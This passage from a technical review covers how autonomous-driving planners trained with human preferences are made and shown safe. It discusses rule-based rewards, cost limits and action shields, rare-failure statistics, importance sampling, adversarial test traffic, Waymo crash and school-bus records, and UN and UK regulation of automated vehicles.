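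Karagulle and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. In each scenario, eight people compared 50 pairs of rule-abiding trajectories. The fixed rules did not reduce accuracy. The method predicted 77.0% of held-out choices at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, compared with 75.7% and 88.4% for a Bradley–Terry model.

For one participant, they then paired trajectories that stopped properly with ones that broke the rule. The Bradley–Terry model, whose training data contained no violations, ranked the proper stop higher in only 40% of 100 pairs, although one of its features measured compliance with the rule. Adding 50 pairs that included violations to the training data raised the figure to 87%. The rule-based method scored 100% in both cases, as its design guarantees. That guarantee is an advantage when developers cannot collect examples of dangerous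 driving.

The guarantee covers only the ranking of trajectories, though, and only for rules that someone has included in the formula. It also helps little when every available trajectory breaks a rule, as when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane. The ranking of the violations then depends on weights set by people's answers. Those weights are meant for choosing between lawful trajectories and may not reflect which violation is worse.

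Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, kept the guarantee and extended the method to rankings and demonstrations. They also replaced the random search for weights with a solver that can find the best ones given enough time. They tested the method on robot navigation and Formula 1 results, not on road driving.

The racing test shows that a close fit to past choices is not evidence that a set of rules is complete. With a full description of a good race, the method ordered 85.3% of pairs of cars correctly, both in the training races and in a later one. When the researchers left out lap times, accuracy rose to 90.2% on the training races but fell to 64.7% on the later one. These figures include cars that did not start or finish. Without those cars, leaving out lap times made no difference to accuracy on the later race.

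### Limiting the average cost of a merge

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the user's attitude to risk to help set a safety limit. The planner maximises its reward while keeping its expected total cost below that limit. Collisions, pointless decisions and predicted problems, such as reaching the end of the merging lane without having merged, add to the cost.

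Hand-written rules combine the user's risk setting with the traffic density to produce a cost limit between 0 and 0.1. For instance, a risk setting of 45% at a density of 0.57 gives 0.0595. During training, the algorithm multiplies the cost by a number λ and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises λ while the cost is above the limit, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

Like the limit on loss in the previous section, this one applies only to the average. If a collision carried a penalty of 1 point and nothing else were penalized, a limit of 0.05 would allow a collision in one merge out of 20.

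Li and colleagues therefore added an *action shield*, which predicts the result of the planner's chosen action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. For example, if the shield predicts that moving left would cause a collision, the car slows down instead. They tested each version on 400 simulated merges at each of three traffic densities.

| Version | Average cost, dense traffic | Collisions, dense traffic | Collisions, medium traffic |
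|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit or shield | 0.44 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cost limit | 0.23 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Cost limit and shield | 0.02 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Cost limit, shield and improved learning | 0.02 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The shield greatly reduced the average cost but did not clearly reduce collisions. In dense traffic, the collision rates of 0.3% and 1.0% correspond to about one and four collisions, too few to tell the versions apart. A standard PPO planner with no cost limit also had an average cost of only 0.01 to 0.03, although it collided in 1.8% of merges in medium traffic. All of these collision rates are far too high for a real motorway.

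The paper includes a proof that the shield improves safety, but the proof assumes that each replacement action is safer than the one it replaces. That may not hold when the shield slows the car with a lorry close behind. The shield predicts whether a move left is safe by treating the speed of nearby vehicles as constant, so it could miss a driver who accelerates to close the gap.

Li and colleagues varied the cost limit, which is the user's risk setting, from 0.001 to 0.1. The reward hardly changed, but high limits led to much higher costs. In this simulator, a user who accepted more risk would have gained almost nothing from it. They did not ask any users to judge the resulting merges.

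### Checking every action against a safe distance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter shield. Before each action, the shield checks the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in the current lane and the adjacent one, using a braking formula similar to the one in RSS. If only the vehicle directly ahead is too close, the car may slow down or change lane but may not hold its speed or accelerate.

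The planner contains up to 11 neural networks, which choose from different sets of actions. When the shield rejects the first network's choice, a network without that action chooses instead. The reward is hand-written rather than learned from human feedback, but the same shield could work with a learned reward.

The researchers tested merging and leaving the motorway, each in 1,000 simulated runs. In a harder version, other vehicles sometimes forced their way into the automated car's lane.

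| Scenario | Runs without a collision | Successful merge or exit |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 100% | 89.8% |
| Merging with forced lane changes | 95.4% | 94.2% |
| Exiting | 100% | 80.2% |
| Exiting with forced lane changes | 92.7% | 81.5% |

A planner with no shield avoided collisions in 97.3% of ordinary merges but merged successfully in only 59.3%, so the limits do not seem to be why the shielded planner failed to complete some merges. A simpler shield, which picks the highest-valued permitted action, also avoided every collision in ordinary merging and succeeded 87.0% of the time. This suggests that the safe-distance check itself accounts for most of the benefit there. With forced lane changes, the simpler shield avoided collisions in 89.7% of merges, so the extra networks may have helped more in that setting.

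The results with forced lane changes show what happens when the shield's assumptions fail. Its formula accounts for the vehicle ahead braking, but not for a vehicle swerving into the gap. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both too close and a lane change is also unsafe, the shield only permits holding the current speed, which may be the least bad choice but is not safe.

Conditions were also easier than on a real motorway. The planner received the exact position of every vehicle from the simulator, and the car's top speed was 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The planner chose only between changing speed and changing lane, and the simulator's controller handled the steering. The shield had no limit on border margin.

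### Teaching safety through preference pairs

*DriveDPO* takes the softer approach of building safety into the preference pairs. For each scene, it samples 1,024 trajectories from the planner. The preferred trajectory has the best combination of PDMS (the rule-based score described earlier) and similarity to the human driver's path. The rejected trajectory is the one closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3.

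This choice focuses training on dangerous plans that resemble human driving, which ordinary imitation barely penalises. After training on these pairs, the share of plans that stayed within the drivable area rose from 97.3% to 98.1%, and the share without an at-fault collision rose from 97.9% to 98.5%.

These gains are useful, but they do not guarantee safety. Nearly 2% of plans still left the drivable area, and the planner successfully completed only 30.6% of routes in closed loop on Bench2Drive. PDMS also does not account for border margin.

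One of the paper's comparisons supports training on human driving as well as rules. Before the preference stage, a planner that learned from the rules alone avoided at-fault collisions in 95.3% of scenes, compared with 97.9% for one that also learned from human driving. Both stayed on the drivable area equally often. The human examples apparently contained safety information that the planner did not learn from the rules alone.

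### Falling back on a traffic model

The methods so far limit what a planner may do or learn. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) instead try to guarantee a minimum standard of performance when human feedback is poor, as when a supervisor is tired or distracted. Their method, PE-RLHF, compares the supervisor's action with one from a physics-based model, such as an established traffic-flow model, and carries out the action with the higher estimated value.

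Huang and colleagues state that their planner will do at least as well as the physics-based model, even if the human feedback gets worse. They also report better safety and efficiency than earlier methods in experiments with feedback of varying quality. However, choosing the better action depends on accurate value estimates, so they average the estimates of several neural networks. The guarantee is also statistical, so it does not rule out a crash on a particular drive.

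Performing as well as the fallback is reassuring only if the fallback suits the manoeuvre. Yan and colleagues tested a different system, in which a car-following model took over whenever the learned planner behaved unsafely. The system avoided collisions in only 48.2% of ordinary merges. It avoided them in 85.3% of cases when other vehicles forced lane changes, so the low figure may partly reflect the researchers' setup. But a model designed to keep a safe distance within a lane may not be able to determine when to leave it, and may have no information about the barrier beside it.

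### What a border limit catches and misses

A developer can add a limit for the border directly, for example by letting the planner choose only trajectories that, according to its map, stay at least 0.5 metres from the border.

| Situation | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|
| The learned reward favours a faster merge with a 5 cm margin | Blocks the merge |
| The reward gives points for moving right, even beside a central barrier | Stops the car 50 cm from the barrier |
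| The barrier is 40 cm closer than the map shows | Allows a real margin of 10 cm |
| The car drifts 30 cm from its planned path | Allows a real margin of 20 cm |
| Roadworks cones are missing from the map | No protection unless the sensors detect them |
| The merging lane narrows to 2.5 m | Blocks every path in the lane for a car 1.8 m wide |

The first two rows show that the limit works however badly the reward represents the border, and without examples of close approaches. This is its main benefit. The limit must apply to the whole car, though. If the planner checks only that the car's centre is within the roadway, almost half the car could be over the edge without breaking the limit.

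A planner may also use up all the space that the limit allows. If the reward favours the shortest path and ignores the barrier, the best permitted trajectory may run exactly 50 centimetres from it. If the combined error from the map, sensors and steering is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, a car aiming for that margin would touch the barrier in about one pass out of 160.

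Reducing the chance to one in a million would take a planned margin of 95 centimetres. A car in the middle of its lane may have only 90 centimetres on each side, so this limit would forbid normal driving. If the standard deviation were 5 centimetres, a margin of 24 centimetres would be enough. In practice, large errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts, for instance when a barrier has moved since someone made the map.

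The narrow lane needs a different solution because no permitted trajectory exists. Braking to a halt there may be dangerous. A developer could allow a smaller margin at lower speeds, provided the car starts slowing well before the lane narrows. They would also have to decide in advance which limit to relax when two conflict, such as the clearance to a cyclist and the margin to the far edge of the road.

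Where there is room to spare, the learned reward should still include the border margin. Margins of 50 and 90 centimetres both satisfy the limit, but people may reasonably prefer the larger margin.

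## Measuring rare failures in simulation and on the road

Even if a reward function ranks every border margin correctly, the car can still hit the barrier because the steering drifts, the map is out of date or another driver closes the gap. Developers can measure how often this happens only by running the planner, but good planners seldom fail, so a long test may record no failures.

### How many clean merges are enough

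Suppose a planner fails with probability *p* on each merge and the merges are independent. The chance of *n* merges in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit after a clean record:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 3,000 merges without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires about 3 million merges without a failure, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 600 days if each car merged 50 times a day. If one merge fails, the number required rises to about 4.7 million.

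The merges also have to be independent and similar to those the car will meet later. A thousand simulated runs of one merge, with nearly identical traffic, provide little more evidence than a single run. After a software update, merges the old version completed without failure are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, that automated vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. They judged that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence. Smith (2018) quotes one of their examples in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100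 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

RAND also estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate relied on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't affect the 275 million figure, because the 3/*n* rule gives the same number without assuming a normal distribution.

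Another criticism is that this arithmetic ignores everything else a developer knows about the car. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* prefers to ask how much driving without a failure adds to the developer's existing confidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that their planner fails once in 10 million merges and a 10% chance that it fails once in 100,000. After 100,000 merges without a failure, the chance that it has the higher failure rate falls from 10% to 4%. If that chance had started at 50%, it would still be 27%. The contributor adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

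Failures per mile is also a poor measure of safety in a rare manoeuvre. Suppose two fleets each drive 300 million miles without touching a barrier during a merge. One drives on motorways and merges every 10 miles, or 30 million times in total. The other drives in cities and joins a motorway once every 10,000 miles, or 30,000 times. Their records per mile are identical, but the upper limit on the failure rate per merge is one in 10 million for the first fleet and one in 10,000 for the second. If only one merge in 1,000 involves a lane narrowed by roadworks, the limit for those merges is one in 10,000 even for the motorway fleet.

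### Making dangerous merges more common

Simulation lets developers test the dangerous cases more often than they occur, then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Each simulated merge gets a weight:

weight = probability of this merge on real roads / probability of this merge in the test

Suppose the driver behind speeds up to close the gap in one real merge out of 10,000, and the planner hits something in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. The true failure rate is then one in a million. A developer runs 20,000 simulated merges and has the driver close the gap in half of them. Each merge in that half has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 100 of them end in a collision, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is also one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million merges to see as many collisions.

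The estimate depends on knowing how real drivers behave. If they close the gap in one merge out of 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. A single unexpected collision can also change the estimate greatly. If it occurred in a merge where the driver behaved normally, it would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate from one in a million to roughly one in 10,000. A developer should investigate such a collision rather than treat it as an outlier.

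Dangerous combinations of driver behavior are hard to pick by hand because traffic involves many drivers making many choices. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) started from a model of natural driving and trained the surrounding vehicles to find these combinations. They used weights to keep the crash estimate unbiased, and reported that their method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks while software added virtual traffic.

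Training those vehicles is difficult because most moments of driving don't affect whether a crash happens. A minute of simulated traffic at ten steps per second has 600 steps, and perhaps 20 of them matter. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes the other steps and joins the critical ones, so that the training signal from a crash reaches the decisions that led to it. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines a critical state as one whose estimated crash value, averaged over several models, is above zero.

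Under that definition, if the simulator counts only collisions between vehicles as crashes, a car drifting towards a barrier on an empty road is never in a critical state, and the search will ignore it. The method could include such cases. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the Michigan team that developed the method concentrated on moving objects and road geometry, and could add factors such as weather.

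### Training an opponent

Adversarial testing drops the real-world probabilities and simply looks for traffic that makes the planner fail. The same search can supply training examples. In ADV-0, a method from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), an attacker controls another vehicle and the planner tries to cope with it. They take turns to improve:

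1. The attacker proposes several paths for its vehicle in a recorded traffic scene.
2. Software estimates the planner's total reward against each path.
3. The attacker learns to prefer the paths that lower this reward most, using a formula like DPO's, with a penalty for straying too far from ordinary traffic.
4. The planner trains against the improved attacker.

The preferences in step 3 come from the software, not from people. After this training, the simulated crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for one existing planner, PlanTF, and from 39.6% to 30.5% for another, SMART. Both planners also completed more of their routes.

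The researchers then tested planners on recorded scenes chosen for danger, such as those with a TTC below 0.4 seconds. When the traffic in these scenes reacted to the car, planners trained with ADV-0 had near misses 63% of the time, compared with 90% for planners trained only on replayed traffic. Their average minimum TTC was 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.59. This is better evidence than results against the attacker alone, since the planners hadn't trained on these scenes. But all the rates come from deliberately difficult traffic, so they aren't estimates of crash rates on ordinary roads.

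The paper also proves a lower limit on the planner's reward in real traffic. It subtracts a correction from the reward earned against the attacker:

correction = √2 × γ × (largest possible value) × √(divergence) / (1 − γ)

The divergence measures how much the attacker's behavior differs from ordinary traffic. When γ is 0.99 and the divergence is only 0.01, the correction is 14 times the planner's largest possible value, so the limit guarantees nothing in practice. The simulation results are a better reason to use the method.

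ADV-0's attacker lowers the planner's whole reward instead of just causing collisions, so it can also find failures such as leaving the road or stalling at a junction. But if a learned reward is the same at 5 and 60 centimetres from a barrier, pushing the car towards the barrier doesn't lower the reward until the car touches it. A tester should therefore give the attacker a separate goal, such as minimising the measured border margin.

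An attacker can also cause crashes that no planner could avoid. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep only crashes for which the tested planner was responsible. A language model wrote reward functions for several kinds of accident, and the researchers trained attackers on each. They then used automatically generated pairs to fit another reward with the Bradley–Terry formula, favouring accidents of the intended kind that were the planner's fault. In a simple highway simulator, their system found more types of failure than an earlier method. It looked for accidents of three types, left lane changes, right lane changes and rear-end collisions, and did not look for cars hitting the edge of the road.

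### Other drivers who react

Many tests use a second vehicle that follows a fixed path. This is reasonable for a sudden cut-in, but on a slip road two drivers have several seconds to respond to each other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, therefore built simulated motorway drivers who reason at levels 0 to 2, like those in the study of recorded merges described earlier, except that a level-0 driver here holds a constant speed. Level-2 drivers also differ in how much they care about the merging car:

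driver's reward = safety + own interest × cos ψ + other car's interest × sin ψ

At ψ = 0, the other driver considers only its own interests, apart from the shared safety term, and at ψ = 45 degrees it gives the car's interests equal weight. In one test, a considerate driver slowed to let the car in, but the car misinterpreted this and accelerated, coasted, braked hard and crashed. This failure could not have occurred in a test where the other driver kept a constant speed.

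To choose new tests, the method fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then picks some cases where the model predicts a poor result and some where its prediction is uncertain. The table shows how much of the failure region the method covered in 400 tests, compared with a reference set of 10,000 or 20,000 random tests.

| Simulated driver | Random choice of tests | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|
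| Level 0 | 17% | 78% |
| Level 1 | 17% | 69% |
| Level 2 | 0% | 44% |

Adaptive testing was clearly more efficient, but it missed more than half of the failure region against the most sophisticated drivers. Coverage also doesn't measure how often crashes happen, because a large failure region may consist of situations that hardly ever occur. The simulation included only one other car, and both vehicles could only move forwards along fixed lanes, so there was no border margin to measure.

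The choice of simulated drivers can change a planner's score substantially. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested the same planners with eight kinds of traffic in 1,000 interactive scenes, including merges. Scores ran from 0 to 100, and a planner got zero for a scene if it crashed, left the road or failed to reach its goal. A planner trained by driving among copies of itself scored 59 with that kind of traffic, 45 with the rule-based drivers that most benchmarks use, and 37 with replayed recordings. Their best planner's scores ranged from 39 to 74, and the lowest came with cautious drivers, not aggressive ones.

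A developer who reports a single failure rate from simulation should therefore say which model of human drivers the simulation used. Testing with several models helps, though all of them could lack some habit of real drivers, such as flashing the headlights to let a car merge.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and a developer can record them on real roads without simulating any drivers. A *surrogate safety measure*, such as border margin or TTC, describes how close each one came to a crash. *Extreme-value theory* then provides a formula for the far end of the measure's distribution, where there are few or no observations.

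Suppose a fleet records 100,000 merges beside a barrier. None touches it, and 1,000 have a margin below 50 centimetres. On average, those 1,000 fall short of 50 centimetres by 5. Contact would be a shortfall of 50. The usual formula for exceedances beyond a threshold, the generalised Pareto distribution, gives:

contact rate = 0.01 × (1 + 50*ξ* / *σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The value 0.01 is the share of merges below the threshold. The scale *σ* reflects the typical size of the shortfalls, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly shortfalls become rarer as they get larger. When *ξ* is zero, the bracketed part becomes exp(−50/*σ*). With 1,000 close approaches, the 95% interval for *ξ* extends about 0.06 on either side of the estimate. The average shortfall is fixed at 5 centimetres throughout the table.

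| Shape *ξ* | Scale *σ* | Estimated contact rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.06 | 5.3 cm | 1 in 110 million |
| 0 | 5.0 cm | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.06 | 4.7 cm | 1 in 370,000 |

All three curves fit the recorded merges reasonably well, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 300. Even the worst estimate is useful, because the 3/*n* rule, which uses only the absence of contact, can't rule out a rate of one in 33,000 from the same merges.

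The improvement depends on contacts being an extreme form of the same behaviour as near misses, which the recordings can't confirm. If small shortfalls come from ordinary steering wobble but contacts come from barriers missing from the map, the curve describes the wobble and omits the main danger. A developer should fit separate curves for different edges and speeds, and check whether the estimate changes when the threshold moves from 50 to 40 centimetres.

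Training can also make a surrogate less predictive of the danger it is meant to track. If a planner is rewarded for keeping a margin above 50 centimetres, near misses may become rarer while map errors cause as many contacts as before, so the extrapolated contact rate would fall even though the real rate had not. For this reason, it makes sense to keep at least one surrogate out of the reward. When the merges are simulated, any faults in the simulated drivers also affect the curve.

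### What robotaxi crash data cover

The largest body of public road evidence is about Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its crash record shows which failures data from a large fleet can already rule out, though it doesn't measure the quality of any reward function because it reflects the whole system, including sensors, maps and remote staff.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but the company says this is still too few miles for a separate result on deaths.

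*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a difference in the same direction over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

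Neither source has a category for merging or overtaking. The closest categories are below, though the sources define them slightly differently. The first two columns of figures compare the number of crashes expected of human drivers with the number Waymo had. The last column gives Waymo's crash rate as a fraction of the human rate.

| Crash type | Injury crashes, human and Waymo | Airbag crashes, human and Waymo | Rate ratio in Teoh and colleagues (95% interval) |
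|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 and 12 | 23 and 3 | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.45) |
| Single vehicle | 72 and 2 | 54 and 0 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Head-on | not listed | 13 and 9 | 0.45 (0.14 to 1.38) |
| Fixed object | not listed | not listed | 0.15 (0.02 to 1.09) |

The single-vehicle row is the most relevant to road edges. With no airbag crashes of this type in 271.3 million miles, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the rate of one per 90 million miles, against a human rate of about one per 5 million. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Teoh as saying that Waymo's vehicles "have never run off the road into trees". The head-on results, which bear on two-way overtaking, are much less certain. They also count crashes regardless of fault, so some may involve another driver who crossed the center line.

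These comparisons leave out motorways. Teoh and colleagues excluded them because Waymo did not drive there without a human during the study, and Waymo says that its motorway mileage is still too low to compare. Nearly half of the 64 crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, and none where it was above 45 mph. A good record on these streets is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars would join a motorway at 65 mph.

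Light contact with a border may also go uncounted. Teoh and colleagues reviewed crashes for all companies and found nine that involved a fixed object, seven of which they judged too minor for a police report. The damage threshold for federal reporting rose in June 2025, which probably removes more of these scrapes from the public data. A car that passes 5 centimetres from a barrier creates no crash report.

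Counts of sideswipes need similar care. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types for all American operators of automated cars with the mix for human drivers, a method that needs no mileage data. The share of single-vehicle crashes for automated cars was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on the definitions used. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. Many of these crashes are therefore weak evidence of how the automated car changes lanes.

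The definition of a serious crash can reverse the result. When Jang counted any crash after which a vehicle was towed, same-direction sideswipes made up a share of automated cars' crashes 2.2 times as large as their share of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only crashes after which the other vehicle was towed, the ratio was 0.34. Operators often tow an automated car even when the damage is slight, because it can't resume driving itself.

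### Violations that caused no crash

A low crash rate can hide a repeated fault in one kind of encounter. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around one (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Topka, head of the agency's defects office, later wrote to Waymo about 19 documented incidents listed by the school district in Austin, Texas. By December the district had told CBS News that it knew of 20 (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

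Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and told NHTSA in its recall report that it had installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. It said that illegally passing school buses had led to 12 citations but no collisions. The school district reported five more violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cases may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but the December case came after Waymo had finished installing it.

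The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is also examining the incidents, including one on 12 January 2026. *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, March 2026) reported that a mistake by remote staff had allowed a car to pass a bus in Austin. That case cannot be attributed solely to a planner choosing a bad trajectory, and it gives no reason to blame a learned reward.

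These incidents are best measured per stopped school bus the cars met, because even millions of miles on streets without school buses would not show whether the fix worked. If the cars had illegally passed one bus in 100 before the fix, Waymo would need about 300 encounters afterwards without an illegal pass to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 1%.

NHTSA opened a separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2025, after reports that included cars entering opposing lanes during or after a turn and crossing double yellow lines while going straight. A human driver must supervise this system, so the number of crashes depends partly on how quickly the driver reacts. A serious error can also be harmless if the oncoming lane is empty. Testers therefore need to count every crossing, whether or not anyone was coming. As with the school buses, they can't tell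 from a crossing alone whether the fault is in the perception, the map or the planner.

### A test set for close border approaches

A developer can use matched pairs to check how the reward ranks border margins. To check what the car does, the developer could run the test set below in closed loop for motorway merges. All the values are illustrative.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Approach speed | 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 metres per second |
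| Lane width at the narrowest point | 2.5, 3.0 and 3.6 metres |
| Edge | Concrete barrier, kerb, grass verge, solid line beside a hard shoulder, row of cones, end of the merging lane |
| Traffic | None; a driver who yields, holds speed, closes the gap or hesitates |
| Fault | None, edge 30 cm closer than on the map, edge missing from the map, 20 cm of steering drift |

Running each of the 1,800 combinations 300 times, with different starting positions and several models of the other drivers, takes 540,000 runs, or 3,000 hours of simulated driving at 20 seconds per run. If a combination produces no failures in its 300 runs, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. To estimate a rate for real roads, the developer would then weight each combination's failure rate by how often the fleet encounters that combination.

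Overtaking on two-way roads needs a separate version, in which the edges are the solid centre line, the far side of the road and, on the return, the near side. The traffic should include oncoming cars at several distances and a cyclist who needs 1.5 metres of clearance.

The main measurement is the smallest distance from any part of the car's body to the real edge. Testers should take the edge's position from the simulator or a survey, not from the car's own map, because an error in that map would distort the plan and the measurement equally. They should also sample at least 50 times a second, so that a car moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second shifts by no more than a centimetre between samples. Other useful records are the time spent below the safe margin, the sideways speed at the closest point, the time to collision and gap to each vehicle, and how hard other drivers had to brake.

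The safe margin should grow with speed. One simple rule is 0.2 metres plus 0.01 metres for each metre per second, which gives 0.3 metres at 10 metres per second and 0.5 at 30. A car 1.8 metres wide has only 0.35 metres on each side in a 2.5-metre lane, so it would have to slow to 15 metres per second even if it stayed perfectly centred. A planner could pass if it meets all of these conditions:

- It never touches the edge or crosses it unlawfully, with or without a fault.
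- It keeps the safe margin in every run without a fault, and at least 0.15 metres in every run with one.
- It never makes another driver brake harder than 3 metres per second squared.
- It completes at least 95% of merges where a safe gap exists, and stops or continues safely in the rest.

Without the last condition, a car that refused every merge could pass. Legal requirements may add further criteria. The developer should set all the criteria before testing and withhold some combinations from the team that trains the planner, because otherwise the planner may be tuned to the test.

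To see what the learned reward contributed, the developer can run the planner on the same cases before and after fine-tuning. Suppose neither version touches a barrier, but the typical margin falls from 80 to 55 centimetres. Both versions pass, but the fine-tuned one leaves 25 centimetres less room for map and steering errors, and the developer should find out what fine-tuning improved in exchange.

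Testers should then repeat a sample of the cases on a test track with a soft barrier. If the real car's margins are regularly 15 centimetres smaller than the simulated ones, the simulated passes need correcting before anyone relies on them. Once the car is on public roads, the fleet can record the margin of every merge. These records supply the weights for the test set and the near misses for the extrapolation.

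## What standards and regulators ask for

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. The rules these authorities apply mostly cover how the car behaves and how the manufacturer manages safety, and none appears to set a test for a reward function.

A new UN regulation will require a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If a planner learned from human feedback, its manufacturer would struggle to write a convincing safety case without discussing the learned reward.

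### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum approved two texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for members of a 1998 agreement, who write such rules into their own law.

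Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The manufacturer must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to the summary of the global text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

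The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, but they would have to select and interpret any data on human drivers appropriately. Even a large set of recordings would not be a good reference if the drivers in it cut in too closely.

Manufacturers must also define the conditions in which the system may operate, including road types, speed limits, weather and other road users, as the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains. A developer who has tested a learned reward only on motorways could therefore exclude overtaking on two-way roads, which seems much safer than assuming that the reward will work there too.

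### National rules

The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission (2022) adopted four years before the UN vote. The rules set common procedures and technical specifications for the automated driving system.

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but is still working out the details. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten safety principles for deciding which cars may drive themselves. Several apply to overtaking. Cars should follow the Highway Code, keep safe margins in different road and weather conditions, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. If a reward made overtaking safer for the car's occupants by leading the car to pass cyclists more closely, it could breach the last of these, even if total injuries fell.

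The draft sets no numerical crash target, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Under the draft, any data from human drivers used to judge a car's safety should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This condition would apply to a developer who argued that a reward is safe because it reproduces good human driving, although it does not directly regulate training data.

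The United States and China belong to the 1998 agreement but not the 1958 one, so Regulation 185 will not automatically apply in either country. Representatives of both welcomed the UN drafts in March 2026. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards instead of seeking approval before sale, and NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls, as it did over school buses. China has a recommended but not compulsory national standard on hazards from inadequate design, GB/T 43267, which the proposed UN guidance lists as a reference.

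### Numbers for lane changes and cut-ins

An older rule, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), gives more precise limits. It comes from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle forum, and covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. Some can also change lanes. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, so the regulation does not cover overtaking in an oncoming lane.

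The automated car should try not to make a faster vehicle in the new lane slow down at all. If it can't avoid this, the other driver must be able to stay at least one second's travel behind without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. The calculation allows the other driver 0.4 seconds before braking if the automated car detected that vehicle for at least a second while moving towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. If both drivers would otherwise hold their speed, the smallest permitted gap is:

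gap = speed difference × delay + (speed difference)² / (2 × 3) + automated car's speed × 1

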